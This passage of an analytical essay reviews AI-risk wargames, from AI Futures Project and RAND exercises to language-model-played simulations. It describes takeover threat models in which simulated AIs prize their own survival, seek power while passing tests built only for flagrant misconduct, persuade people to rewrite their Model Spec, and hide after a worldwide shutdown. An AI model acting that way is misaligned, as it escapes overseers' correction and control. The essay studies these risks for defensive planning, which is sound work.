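The players were also a narrow group. Most came by word of mouth from circles interested in AI risk, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where that interest is common. Twenty-one games were in the United Kingdom. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked on AI development or governance or were training to. The paper describes this as making the games more realistic, and it does help in judging whether a move is plausible. But it is a drawback for finding something that AI-risk specialists have overlooked, because players who have read the same threat models will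 tend to act them out. The two games with insurance companies may have been more useful for that purpose than the five at conferences, but the paper does not report results by type of group.

The facilitators found that players were often more creative in person, where arguments within a team led to bolder actions. They also found it easier to follow the whole game in one room than across many parallel video calls and private messages. Online games are cheaper to repeat, so an organiser looking for rare pathways has to choose between running more games and running more inventive ones.

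### Giving the AI a player of its own

In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator decides how an advanced AI behaves, but in the exercise run by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the written scenario AI 2027, a player does. According to its *About Us* page, the nonprofit has run the exercise more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 people and about four hours per run. Participants have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

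The exercise begins in an imagined April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen its weights and is running a copy. The organisers start there because it is the last point in their scenario that they consider even close to a robust prediction. Most runs end with the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war.

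The theft is thus a premise of this exercise, whereas Intelligence Rising players have to attempt it. The project drew on more than a dozen earlier exercises to write AI 2027, and the exercise now starts from AI 2027, so agreement between the games and the scenario does not confirm either one.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes an afternoon he spent playing the AI in a simulation. About a dozen people took part, including players for the President and the President's chief of staff, and one man who represented the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable. Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values, which produced an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity.

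Rolling dice to choose the AI's motives can help uncover overlooked threats, because a random draw can produce a mixture that nobody would have picked. An analyst who invents a dangerous AI usually invents one whose danger is obvious. But the designers still decide what is on the list and how likely each entry is. If two thirds of the entries are misaligned, about two thirds of games will have a misaligned AI, whatever the real odds are.

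A person in this role is also a poor substitute for a superintelligence. Adler admits that the plans were probably all worse than what such a system would devise. The game could therefore be too optimistic, since players may defeat a plan that a smarter opponent would have improved. It could also be too pessimistic if the facilitator compensates by letting mediocre plans succeed, assuming that a superintelligence would have found a way.

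More than a dozen exercises still missed some plausible strategies. After the project published AI 2027, a reader objected to it with a list of alternative strategies. A member of the team replied that they were plausible but that none had come up in the wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination, and called the objection the best so far. This is a single anecdote, but it is evidence against assuming that games will always find more than a careful reader of a finished scenario does.

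### Two games about a pause

Thomas Kwa played in two of the project's games. In one, the American government is much more competent and much more afraid of AI catastrophe than the organisers expect, and it leads an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In the other, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government has those qualities and finds both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other players, including the AI companies and Europe, act roughly as the organisers expect they would in reality. The humans easily won the American-led game because they achieved the pause, but the AIs easily won "Optimal China".

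Kwa attributes the difference to what each country could get without a deal. If the United States refuses to pause, it probably wins the race, at some risk that AI takes over. China therefore gains from almost any agreement that gives it a share of the future. When China proposes the pause, it has nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that do not fear a takeover. It couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to back its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

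Negotiators would recognise the logic, so this is at most a threat that specialists know about and pause advocates have left out of their plans. It depends entirely on the American lead in computing power, which was part of the game's setup. Brazil's refusal is more interesting because it shows how a coalition might fail to form, but it is no more reliable than somebody's guess about what Brazil would do.

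Two games are also too few to compare two policies. If each side had an even chance of winning each game, this exact pair of results would occur by luck a quarter of the time. The AI's goals were drawn again for each game, so the Chinese-led game may have had an AI with worse goals. That game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. One of the organisers thought China could have played more aggressively and wanted to try again.

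The organisers' preferences also matter. Kwa's American-led game resembled the plan that the AI Futures Project later recommended in *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A" in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. People who think a plan would work are likely to rule that it works when players try it, even if they don't intend to cheat. A trial would be more convincing if the adjudicator expected the plan to fail.

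#### Tests that looked for flagrant misconduct

In the Chinese-led game, the AI strongly sought power but had some ethical limits. The American companies tested it and found nothing wrong, because they mainly checked for flagrantly misaligned actions, which this AI would not take. Kwa knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, thought this was because suitable test environments are hard to build, and did not know what to do about it.

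Researchers had worried about power-seeking AI for years, but companies may have overlooked a narrower threat: an AI that never lies outrageously or sabotages anything, yet takes every legitimate opportunity to gain influence. A company could have a long list of tests and still miss it. Somebody would need to check companies' actual test plans to show that they had overlooked this threat.

The random draw determined the AI's mix of ambition and scruples, and the players chose the companies' tests. The ruling that the tests missed the problem was not arbitrary, since a test for sabotage does not detect an ambitious AI that refuses to commit sabotage. The result also suggests an experiment with a real AI agent. Researchers could give it many small, permitted chances to acquire more access or authority than its task requires, and count how many it takes.

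#### Persuasion and the rewriting of rules

Kwa also concluded that AIs could in effect take over by persuasion early in the game, when they were very persuasive but not yet more so than all humans. Once AIs passed a certain level of capability, everyone with strategic influence needed AI advisers to keep up. The AIs then used every conflict between humans to advance their own goals.

The players gave the AIs a version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The AIs never had to break a rule, because they influenced the people who wrote the document, and those people changed it to reflect the AIs' values. An AI with bad goals may therefore be less safe than it seems, even if it follows such a document and accepts correction.

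Persuasive AI and badly written rules are both old concerns. The game adds a sequence of events that could be new, in which obedience to the rules becomes dangerous because the AI can influence the people who write them.

How fast the sequence runs depends almost entirely on how persuasive the AI is, which the participants could not measure. Kwa doubts that AIs will be as persuasive in real life as they are in these exercises, but still thinks it possible that an AI will both follow its rules and be highly persuasive. Kwa therefore favours making models avoid undue influence over their users. The sequence also suggests a second intervention, keeping the model under review from advising on changes to its own rules. Neither measure depends on the game's assumption about speed, though both would matter less if AIs turned out to be poor persuaders.

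A simulated power struggle inside an American AI company produced a related result. The AIs put principles such as human rights first and obedience to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a model) second, so it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions. AIs with different system prompts often came into conflict. Unlike the persuasion result, this one is based on a real document, and a company could check it by asking who can change the system prompts of its internal models and who would notice a change.

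#### Missiles and Taiwan's share of computing power

At one point, conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, more important, because a month of its production was now a larger fraction of the computing power that remained.

The reasoning is simple arithmetic. Let *K* be the existing stock of computing power, *m* the amount that Taiwan adds each month, and *d* the fraction of the stock that the strikes destroy. Taiwan's monthly output as a share of the surviving stock is

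*m* / ((1 − *d*) × *K*)

Suppose, for illustration, that Taiwan adds 3 units a month to a stock of 100. If strikes destroy 80 units, the same monthly output becomes 15% of the remaining stock instead of 3%. An attack meant to slow the AI race would then make Taiwan five times as valuable to anyone trying to win the race.

This finding depends less on beliefs about AI than any of Kwa's others. Players chose the strikes, and the consequence holds however clever or persuasive the AIs are, provided that Taiwan's factories survive and its chips can still reach working data centres. An economist could have derived it easily, but only after thinking to ask the question. Kwa adds that the same thing could happen without an attack, if a much more efficient type of AI needed new chips and made the old stock nearly worthless. That generalisation came from reflection after the game, and it may be the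 more useful threat model, because a country that has planned only for missiles would not anticipate it.

### How many AIs to put in the game

A reader of Kwa's account questioned the number of AIs. This reader expects future AIs to get most of their goals from their system prompts and surrounding software, with training mainly setting limits. Millions of copies of one model would then be equally intelligent but have many different goals, and one to four AIs with different prompts would leave out nearly all of that variety.

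Somebody involved in the game replied that computing power is very unevenly distributed. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same system prompt and made up 20% of the world's AI population at the start, and at one point a little over half. The five largest factions held about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The rest could cause trouble and shout warnings but had little power, so representing the AIs as a handful of factions was a reasonable approximation. According to another reply, the general public had access to the most advanced AIs during part of the game. Their AIs did not change the outcome much but could have if there had been a pause.

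The two sides disagree about whether copies with the same instructions act as one. A company's AIs may share a prompt but work for rival departments, and over months their goals may diverge. That would make the largest faction much weaker than its share of computing power suggests, and takeover harder. If their goals stay the same, it is sound to treat the copies as a single actor when studying who ends up in charge.

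A game with four AI factions is less suited to finding overlooked threats. Some failures come from large numbers of AIs interacting with none of them in control, much as a bank run needs many depositors. The game cannot produce such a failure unless the facilitator thinks of it and announces it. The figures of 20% and 90% are also the game's own assumptions, and an organiser could vary them. Running the same scenario once with concentrated computing power and once with scattered computing power would at least show whether the players' plans depend on how it is distributed.

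### A test of the animal movement's strategies

Nineteen leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw in September 2025 to test whether their existing strategies would still work if AI progressed rapidly. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, adapted the AI 2027 exercise for them. The players took roles close to their expertise, such as governments, AI companies, meat producers, advocates and funders, and played four rounds in three hours.

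The scenario opened in January 2029. China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI-run system for farming caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. Advocates campaigned against it in several African regions but had very little effect on consumers, who cared about price and availability. An undercover investigation in China failed. When European Union regulation blocked Golden Wing chicken, China offered a cage-free version to get into the market, a concession that the campaigns had not won.

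The US government banned cultivated meat (grown from cells, without slaughter) in the first round, and alternatives to meat never recovered there. Governments elsewhere invested in them for food security. Vegan employees at a large AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and the strike worked until the company had AI that could replace them. The government then ordered the company to fire them. Some advocacy groups and foundations lost their nonprofit status, while others received enormous gifts from sympathetic AI company staff who had become rich. By the end, the United States and China were close to a world war, and hardly anyone was paying attention to farmed animals.

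The exercise was a harsh test for reasons that had little to do with the groups' strategies. Campaigns that need years to change public opinion had four rounds, and participants complained that the groups had done no serious preparation. There was also nothing to compare the results with, so a group that tried early cooperation with farming companies, for example, might have done just as badly. The organisers said the results were a starting point for exploring strategies, not a prediction, and that next time they would make players direct more of their actions at animals and fewer at the AI race.

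Some of the failures would still happen with a different facilitator. A strike gives workers power only while the employer needs them, so any plan that relies on sympathetic staff at AI companies will stop working once the companies no longer need those staff. An organisation that depends on its tax status can lose most of its income through one government decision. Lawyers and union organisers already know about both weaknesses, so these count as overlooked threats only if the movement's written plans omit them, which the organisations can check.

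One reader of the results was struck by the idea that governments might brand animal advocates as terrorists. The United States had already passed its Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in 2006, so others had not overlooked this danger, even though it was new to the reader.

The organisers also noticed that all their runs had moved towards war between the United States and China. Those runs were all derived from the same exercise, which begins with a race between the two countries. Only a few of the AI Futures Project's much larger set of runs reached a world war, so the pattern is probably due partly to the organisers' scenario or to the small number of games.

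### Rulings made in a hurry

One person who played the AI Futures exercise for more than six hours and a similar game for an hour and a half thought they learned about as much from each. In both, they wished they could trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies, but the game master had little time to decide on each response.

If half of a half-hour round like Adler's, with 12 players, goes to resolving one action per player, the facilitator has 75 seconds for each. Intelligence Rising limits each team to two policy actions, which reduces the load to at most eight open-ended rulings a turn, but these can include whether a country wins a war. A facilitator with 75 seconds will fall back on what they already believe. This hurts discovery most, because they have no ready answer for an unusual move.

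Sometimes the ruling that decides a game comes after play has stopped. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a blog post by a player in another exercise based on AI 2027, describes a game in which an AI openly went rogue and the humans responded by unplugging every server in the world. This took some months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that they had lost, because the AI would outmanoeuvre everyone through hacking, manipulation or something they would never think of.

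The humans' defeat rested on the players' shared belief about what a superintelligence can do, not on moves that anyone played out, and players with different beliefs could have declared the humans winners. The earlier moves are more informative. The players discovered that a worldwide shutdown is slow and that it also disables the AIs that might have helped find the escaped one. An emergency plan could address both problems, for instance by deciding in advance which systems to turn off last.

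A simple calculation shows how much a single ruling can matter. Suppose the AI wins 90% of games in which the facilitator treats it as highly persuasive and 20% of the others. A facilitator who makes that ruling in 80% of games will report that the AI wins 76% of the time:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

A more sceptical facilitator, who makes the ruling in 30% of games, will report 41%, even though the players behave identically. The two rates of 90% and 20% are more useful than either total, because readers can apply their own view of how persuasive AI will be. Facilitators would need to record each important ruling and the reason for it during the game to obtain these rates.

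Larger wargames often have a white cell, one or more people whose only job is to adjudicate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that organisers use one when they need objectivity or want to prevent doubts about the facilitator. Two adjudicators who disagree about AI could rule separately on the same move, and the game could continue along both branches if their rulings differ. This would double the work from that point on, so it would be practical only for the few rulings that decide a game.

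## Crisis exercises with officials and experts

Facilitators of AI takeover games have to decide within minutes whether an inventive plan succeeds. The RAND Corporation's "Day After AGI" exercises avoid most such rulings. Players act as the senior officials of an American government in crisis and recommend what the President should do, and nobody decides whether the recommendation would have worked. RAND's researchers want to know what the players lacked when they had to choose a recommendation.

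Artificial general intelligence (AGI) often means AI that can perform every intellectual task a person can, though experts disagree about the definition. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that AGI's potential effects are so large and uncertain that the US government will probably make policy in response to particular incidents rather than settle it in advance, but that it can prepare for such incidents. Rich Girven of RAND reported in October 2025 that the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year, for more than 1,400 player-hours. The number of simulations is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page.

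### Two hours as the National Security Council

Each exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation. In the usual version, they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the President in a crisis, and the facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. Participants defend the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything the scenario doesn't specify is the same as today.

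In turn 1, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information and answers questions. The group then discusses its objectives and the courses of action that its imaginary staffs have prepared. In turn 2, the crisis has worsened or taken an unexpected direction. The group receives another briefing, advises the President again, and reviews its earlier advice. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it.

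RAND kept the format short so that it could repeat a scenario with many different groups. The script changes only slightly between sessions, so differences in the groups' advice come mostly from who took part. In a game with open adjudication, they might instead come from an adjudicator's earlier ruling.

### From notes to proposals

A notetaker records each discussion. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes and draw up three lists:

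- **Key issues** are the judgements on which the group's advice depended, such as who launched an attack.
- **Capabilities** are things the players wanted and did not have.
- **Playbooks** are plans that somebody should have written before the crisis.

A discussion in Robot Insurgency, a scenario about a cyberattack on machines and infrastructure, shows how the lists connect. Players wanted to shut down only the most dangerous robots, vehicles and control systems, but they did not know which systems were most at risk or whether the government could switch them off. The analysts recorded the choice of what to shut down as a key issue. The corresponding capability is a targeted shutdown, carried out with the companies that make and run the machines, and the playbook sets out how to do it without catastrophic effects on residents. Officials could start now by listing such systems and asking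 manufacturers about physical off switches and manual backups.

This is the clearest published procedure for deriving candidate interventions from an exercise. Each proposal is tied to a moment when someone needed it, so a critic can ask whether the need was real and whether the proposal meets it. The procedure still relies heavily on analysts' judgment, because notetakers also record needs that participants only imply. RAND could check how much the results depend on that judgment by having two analysts sort the same notes separately.

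Players also give up nothing to get what they ask for. Smith and colleagues list seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks from four sessions of Robot Insurgency, but the procedure includes no step for weighing any of them against the resources it would require. Limiting each group to three items would reveal more about priorities.

### Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In turn 1, a cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In turn 2, a week later, the government learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide, are taking over factories, and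 do not communicate.

In every session, the players' advice in turn 1 depended on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. A government can't easily mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close technical cooperation.

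Smith and colleagues present this as a need for attribution, but it is also a threat model. Uncontrolled agents attack, the United States blames China and mobilises, and China prepares to defend itself. The two governments whose cooperation could contain the agents are now close to war. The agents don't have to intend this escalation, and each step follows from sensible players' advice.

#### The three remedies

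The players' main proposals were rapid attribution, more resilient infrastructure and a response plan written beforehand.

To attribute an incident, participants wanted a way to study an AI model quickly, find out who made or owned it, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Many doubted that the government could do this alone, because most AI specialists work for private companies and the evidence would be on networks the government doesn't own.

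Resilience makes attribution more useful because it gives investigators time. Suppose that the right response would limit the damage to 20 units if the government chose it immediately, that each day of delay adds 5 units, and that the damage stops growing at 50 because little is left to break. Knowing the culprit then helps only if the answer arrives within six days:

(50 − 20) / 5 = 6

If hardened infrastructure reduces the daily damage to 2 units, the limit becomes 15 days. These numbers are invented, but the scenario has the same problem. The players learn the truth after a week, and by then many of them think an effective response might be nearly impossible. An attribution team that needs a week may therefore be of little use by itself. A fast team that gives the wrong answer could be worse than none, since it would remove the doubt that was keeping the government from acting.

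Players also looked for "no-regret" options, meaning responses that would make sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. "No-regret" is too strong a label for some of these, because isolating a data centre could stop a hospital from working even if it may be the right response whoever is to blame. The players also asked for estimates of the wider harm from emergency measures.

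The proposed response plan would cover how to find, track and shut down compromised systems. It would also have to settle what to ask of the public, which two groups discussed in turn 2 without either reaching agreement. Some players wanted civilians to help with defence, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment the government needed and make the damage worse.

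#### What the players added to the script

Some of these results were already partly in the briefing. In Smith and colleagues' summary of turn 1, the government is struggling to attribute the attack and considering both military options and a shutdown of digital systems, so it is unsurprising that players discussed attribution and shutdowns. Players contributed more when they saw that the responses to different culprits conflicted, that other states might exploit the confusion to attack, and that civilians might act on their own.

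One group noticed that most of the proposed responses relied on telecommunications that the agents would probably have compromised. If one group in four makes this point, a single session has a 25% chance of including it, and four sessions have a 68% chance of including it at least once. Repeating the scenario is therefore worthwhile even when most of the discussion is the same. Smith and colleagues kept this remark, which analysts looking only for common themes would discard.

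The players' backgrounds also affect how much weight their remarks deserve. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. The third session had nine junior analysts and no current or former principals, whereas everyone in the fourth had worked in government. These different groups gave similar advice, which is reassuring. But when players said that the United States had no adequate plan, some were speaking from experience and others were guessing. Checking that claim would require seeing the government's actual plans, some of which may be secret.

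### Needs that recur and needs that belong to one crisis

RAND has published findings from several other scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers a race to AGI, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) combines insights from games about economic disruption played between April 2025 and May 2026. In October 2025, Girven promised a report on a scenario called Cyber Surprise.

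RAND Europe used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each country. It developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the sessions.

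| Scenario | Sessions | What the players face | Needs that belong mainly to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack, later traced to uncontrolled AI agents | Targeted shutdowns, ways to counterattack an AI, rules of engagement |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | A $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within a year, then an American company that says it has AGI and wants government support | Money, energy and government data for AI companies |
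| Viral Uplift | 10 | Accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Biological surveillance and early warning |
| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 | AI that causes severe economic disruption | Help for workers who lose their jobs faster than safety nets can cope |
| European cyber exercise | 3 | Criminals exploit an AI model that the government backed, then a freely downloadable rival appears | A way to act against a company the state has funded |

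The need to judge AI systems without relying on their developers comes up in three of these scenarios. Players in Robot Insurgency needed to do this to identify the attacker, and players in Two Moonshots needed to do it to decide whether to believe China's timetable and the American company's announcement. The European officials had only the developer's account of how dangerous its model was.

The same three scenarios showed that governments need agreed ways of working with AI companies. The problem is most uncomfortable in the European version, where the government had publicly backed the developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. Shamir and colleagues suggest that public funding and procurement could give governments leverage to obtain information. This would work best if officials wrote the conditions into the contract before anything went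 wrong. Governments would also have this leverage only over companies that want the money, and in turn 2 the officials faced a competitor's equally capable model, which had few safeguards.

Planning ahead is another recurring theme. The European groups spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis, and afterwards asked for thresholds agreed in advance. The American, British, French and German officials who tested a similar procedure during the Cold War ended up arguing about which stage of the crisis they had reached. An agreed threshold would help only if officials can tell whether events have crossed it.

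A need that recurs across scenarios is attractive to the government because nobody knows which crisis will come. But the recurrence is limited evidence that the need is real, because the scenarios share designers, a format and three questions. Each also begins by giving officials too little information and too little time, and players in almost any scenario written this way will ask for better information and an earlier plan. The European sessions are a somewhat more independent check because other governments' officials took part, but they used the same method.

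The 119 participants in Viral Uplift gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural outbreak. They disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, but better detection is useful in either case.

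In Two Moonshots, the players' advice again depended on a judgement about facts. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Those who were more worried about safety were willing to give up some American advantage to reach an understanding with China. This disagreement is harder to resolve than the one in Robot Insurgency, where investigators can look for traces of an attacker. Judging how long an AGI advantage would last requires a forecast about a technology that nobody in the scenario understands, so a government unit set up to assess the question might produce only another opinion.

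### The wargamer's trilemma

*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off in designing these exercises, called the wargamer's trilemma. Designers want contextual realism (faithfulness to the real world), player engagement, and analytical utility (the ability to isolate a cause and measure its effect), but improving one tends to damage another.

Realistic detail makes results harder to interpret. In SIGNAL, a nuclear game that Reddie and colleagues worked on, players treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia, although nothing on the map said so. Too much detail can also bore players, and one who represents a head of state will lose interest if she has to choose her soldiers' rations. The simplest game gives the cleanest data, but players who don't care about the outcome may choose carelessly. Adding options makes a game more interesting but leaves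 less data on each path through it. A game with two turns has nine paths if each turn offers three options, and 100 if each offers ten.

The International Crisis War Game resembles RAND's exercises in several ways. Players with nuclear and cyber expertise form a national security cabinet and respond to a crisis over three hours. The opponent follows a script, so players' choices in round 1 do not affect round 2. Reddie and colleagues think this limits engagement, because players never face the consequences of their choices. But the script lets the researchers change one part of the scenario and measure how the teams' decisions about nuclear weapons change. They also use invented countries, since players tend to caricature real ones.

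Island Intercept is designed in nearly the opposite way. Players represent the United States and China in a conflict that begins over Taiwan. They use cards that describe their cyber weapons and respond to a live opponent, while an umpire rolls dice to decide what happens. Reddie and colleagues place it closest to engagement.

RAND's exercises are relatively realistic. They use real countries and offices, a date close to the present and, in some sessions, participants who have held the roles they play. Like the International Crisis War Game, they follow a script, so the advice players give in turn 1 does not change what happens in turn 2. This makes the exercises somewhat less engaging. The main analytical benefit of a script is that it allows controlled comparisons, but RAND has not so far used it to make one.

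Using real countries may also have affected the most important result. Players brought their existing views of China to Robot Insurgency, which may partly explain their readiness to consider China as the attacker. The finding would be more secure if groups facing an invented rival reached the same incompatible responses.

### Replaying the crisis with a remedy in place

RAND's researchers choose the threat before an exercise begins. Smith and colleagues say they picked loss of control over AI because people regularly discuss it as a serious risk. The exercises are therefore better at finding gaps in the response to a known threat than at finding unknown threats. The new dangers that come up, such as a mistaken confrontation with China or destructive vigilantes, mostly arise from the response.

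The exercises also have not tested the remedies. Smith and colleagues list this as a next step. Future players might have a tool that quickly attributes the attack, or a version of the scenario in which infrastructure is better protected. Reddie and colleagues describe a game by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano that could serve as a model. More than 250 people each received one of four briefing packets, which varied whether the crisis began with a cyberattack and whether the player could respond with one. The researchers compared how often players with each packet escalated. RAND could give the attribution tool to a random half of its groups and count how many in each half recommend mobilising against China.

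Four sessions would not be enough. Suppose two groups have the tool and two don't, and only the two without it recommend mobilising. Chance would produce this split one time in six even if the tool made no difference. If the tool reduced the share of groups that recommend mobilising from 50% to 10%, researchers would need roughly 20 to 25 sessions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The total, 40 to 50 sessions, is about what RAND ran in the year before October 2025, though across nine scenarios.

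A well-run comparison would show whether officials advise differently when given a correct attribution, but not whether anyone can build a tool that identifies the attacker so quickly, because the scenario would assume that the tool works. Engineers could test that separately by giving investigators traces of simulated attacks and measuring how often, and how fast, they find the source. The exercises also cannot show whether different advice leads to a better outcome. RAND would need an adjudicator for that, and would then face the problem of hurried rulings that its format avoids.

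### Whether anyone has acted on the results

There seems to be no public account of a law, budget or company policy resulting from any of RAND's AGI exercises. RAND initiated the Robot Insurgency work and funded it from its own income and gifts, so no client was waiting for the results. Serving officials from several departments and the intelligence community took part, and some may have taken ideas back to work, though that kind of influence is rarely recorded.

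The best-documented use is in RAND's own later research. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) used observations from five RAND exercises, along with interviews and published literature, to develop a framework for how businesses and civil society can help reduce AI risks. Combining exercises with other evidence is sensible, but it makes it hard to tell how much the exercises contributed. Similarly, if the US government now strengthened its infrastructure, Robot Insurgency could not be given sole credit, because *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a separate RAND report, also recommends resilient infrastructure and more AI expertise in government.

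Governments have shown interest in the method. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, according to the centre's report *AI National Security Scenarios*. In July 2026, members of two US House committees played their own government in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, ran that exercise and describes it in *Red Kraken*. Lawmakers can act on what they learn more directly than RAND's analysts can, but taking part in an exercise doesn't mean they will change policy because of it.

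AI companies also run their own exercises. In *Scoop*, Curi (2026) reports for Axios that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. If Smith and colleagues are right that AI policy will come out of crises, whoever has a plan ready will have an advantage, and the companies' plans may differ from those RAND's players asked for.

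## Language models as the players

A fair test of one remedy could take RAND 40 to 50 sessions with officials, about a year's work. Language models playing presidents, company managers or members of the public could run that many sessions in an afternoon. Their moves may not resemble those of real people. Many runs of one model may also add little to the first few, which is the bigger problem when the aim is to find overlooked threats.

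### One round of a model-played game

Most earlier wargames with language models gave them a fixed menu of moves. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, introduced Snow Globe, a program for games in which players may attempt anything. One of their test games is a crisis between two invented nuclear powers, Azuristan and Crimsonia. Tyriana, a province of Azuristan, declares independence and asks Crimsonia to defend it. A round has five steps:

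1. Each player model receives a role and a goal. For example, the President of Azuristan must avoid war at all costs and preserve the country's sovereignty if possible.
2. The program adds the scenario and a record of everything that has happened so far.
3. It asks each player what it does in response. Neither player sees the other's answer.
4. A further model, the control, adjudicates. Its prompt is to weave the players' plans into a cohesive narrative of the next month and to "include unexpected consequences".
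5. The program adds the plans and the outcome to the record, and the next round starts from there.

In one game, both leaders had peaceful goals. The President offered Tyriana investment and tax breaks while reinforcing the border, and Crimsonia's Premier proposed mediation. The control then wrote that several of Tyriana's leaders had defected to Azuristan and that ethnic tensions were rising elsewhere in both countries. In RAND's Cold War game, a committee had the job of inventing such events, but Hogan and Brennen found that adding three words to the prompt was enough to produce them. Designers can also give each player a separate, incomplete record so that players can misunderstand each other, as Schelling wanted.

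A model that adjudicates doesn't face the time pressure that facilitators of AI takeover games do. An organiser could also submit the same two plans a hundred times and count how many rulings end in war, which would show how much the outcome depends on the ruling. But the players and the adjudicator may be copies of one model, and a model that misses a flaw when writing a plan may well miss it again when judging the plan. Hogan and Brennen also saw the adjudicator repeat itself from move to move and invent plans that the players had not made.

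### The chess-playing robot

Snow Globe also played HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about AI incidents. Participants draw an incident at random, then a series of complications, and respond to each. In the published example, a company's chess-playing robot breaks its seven-year-old opponent's finger during a tournament. A single model, playing the company's management, promised an apology, support for the child's medical treatment, an investigation, and a recall if the robot proved defective. In the next card, employees were furious because most had heard about the accident online or from outsiders. The model promised open forums and better internal communication. A full game can take a small group of people twenty minutes or more, but the simulation took less than a minute on a consumer graphics card.

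People had written both the incident and the complication, so the model discovered neither. Its answers are a competent checklist, which a company could compare with its own response plan to see whether any standard steps are missing. They don't show how the plan might fail, because nobody in the game had a reason to resist it. In a real company, the lawyers might want to delay the apology in case it admitted liability. Snow Globe can include a lawyer as a separate player, and Hogan and Brennen report that models in that role mention legal compliance more often than models playing data scientists.

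### Running the game often enough to see rare outcomes

Hogan and Brennen tested whether a player's character affects the outcome by giving each leader in the Tyriana crisis either a "dove" or a "hawk" goal and running each pairing 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 games between two doves, 4 of 20 between a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 between two hawks. The hawks were told to pursue their aims even if it meant starting a war, so their behavior largely reflects their instructions. The difference between 1 and 4 conflicts could be due to chance, since a gap at least that large would arise about a third of the time if the true rates were equal.

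The one war between two doves is more useful for finding threats. Both leaders had instructions to avoid war at all costs, so the transcript should show how war can start when neither side wants it. An organiser who ran the game only once would have had only a 1-in-20 chance of seeing it. At a minute per game, one computer would take about two days to run the nearly 3,000 games needed for a good chance of seeing even a 1-in-1,000 pathway.

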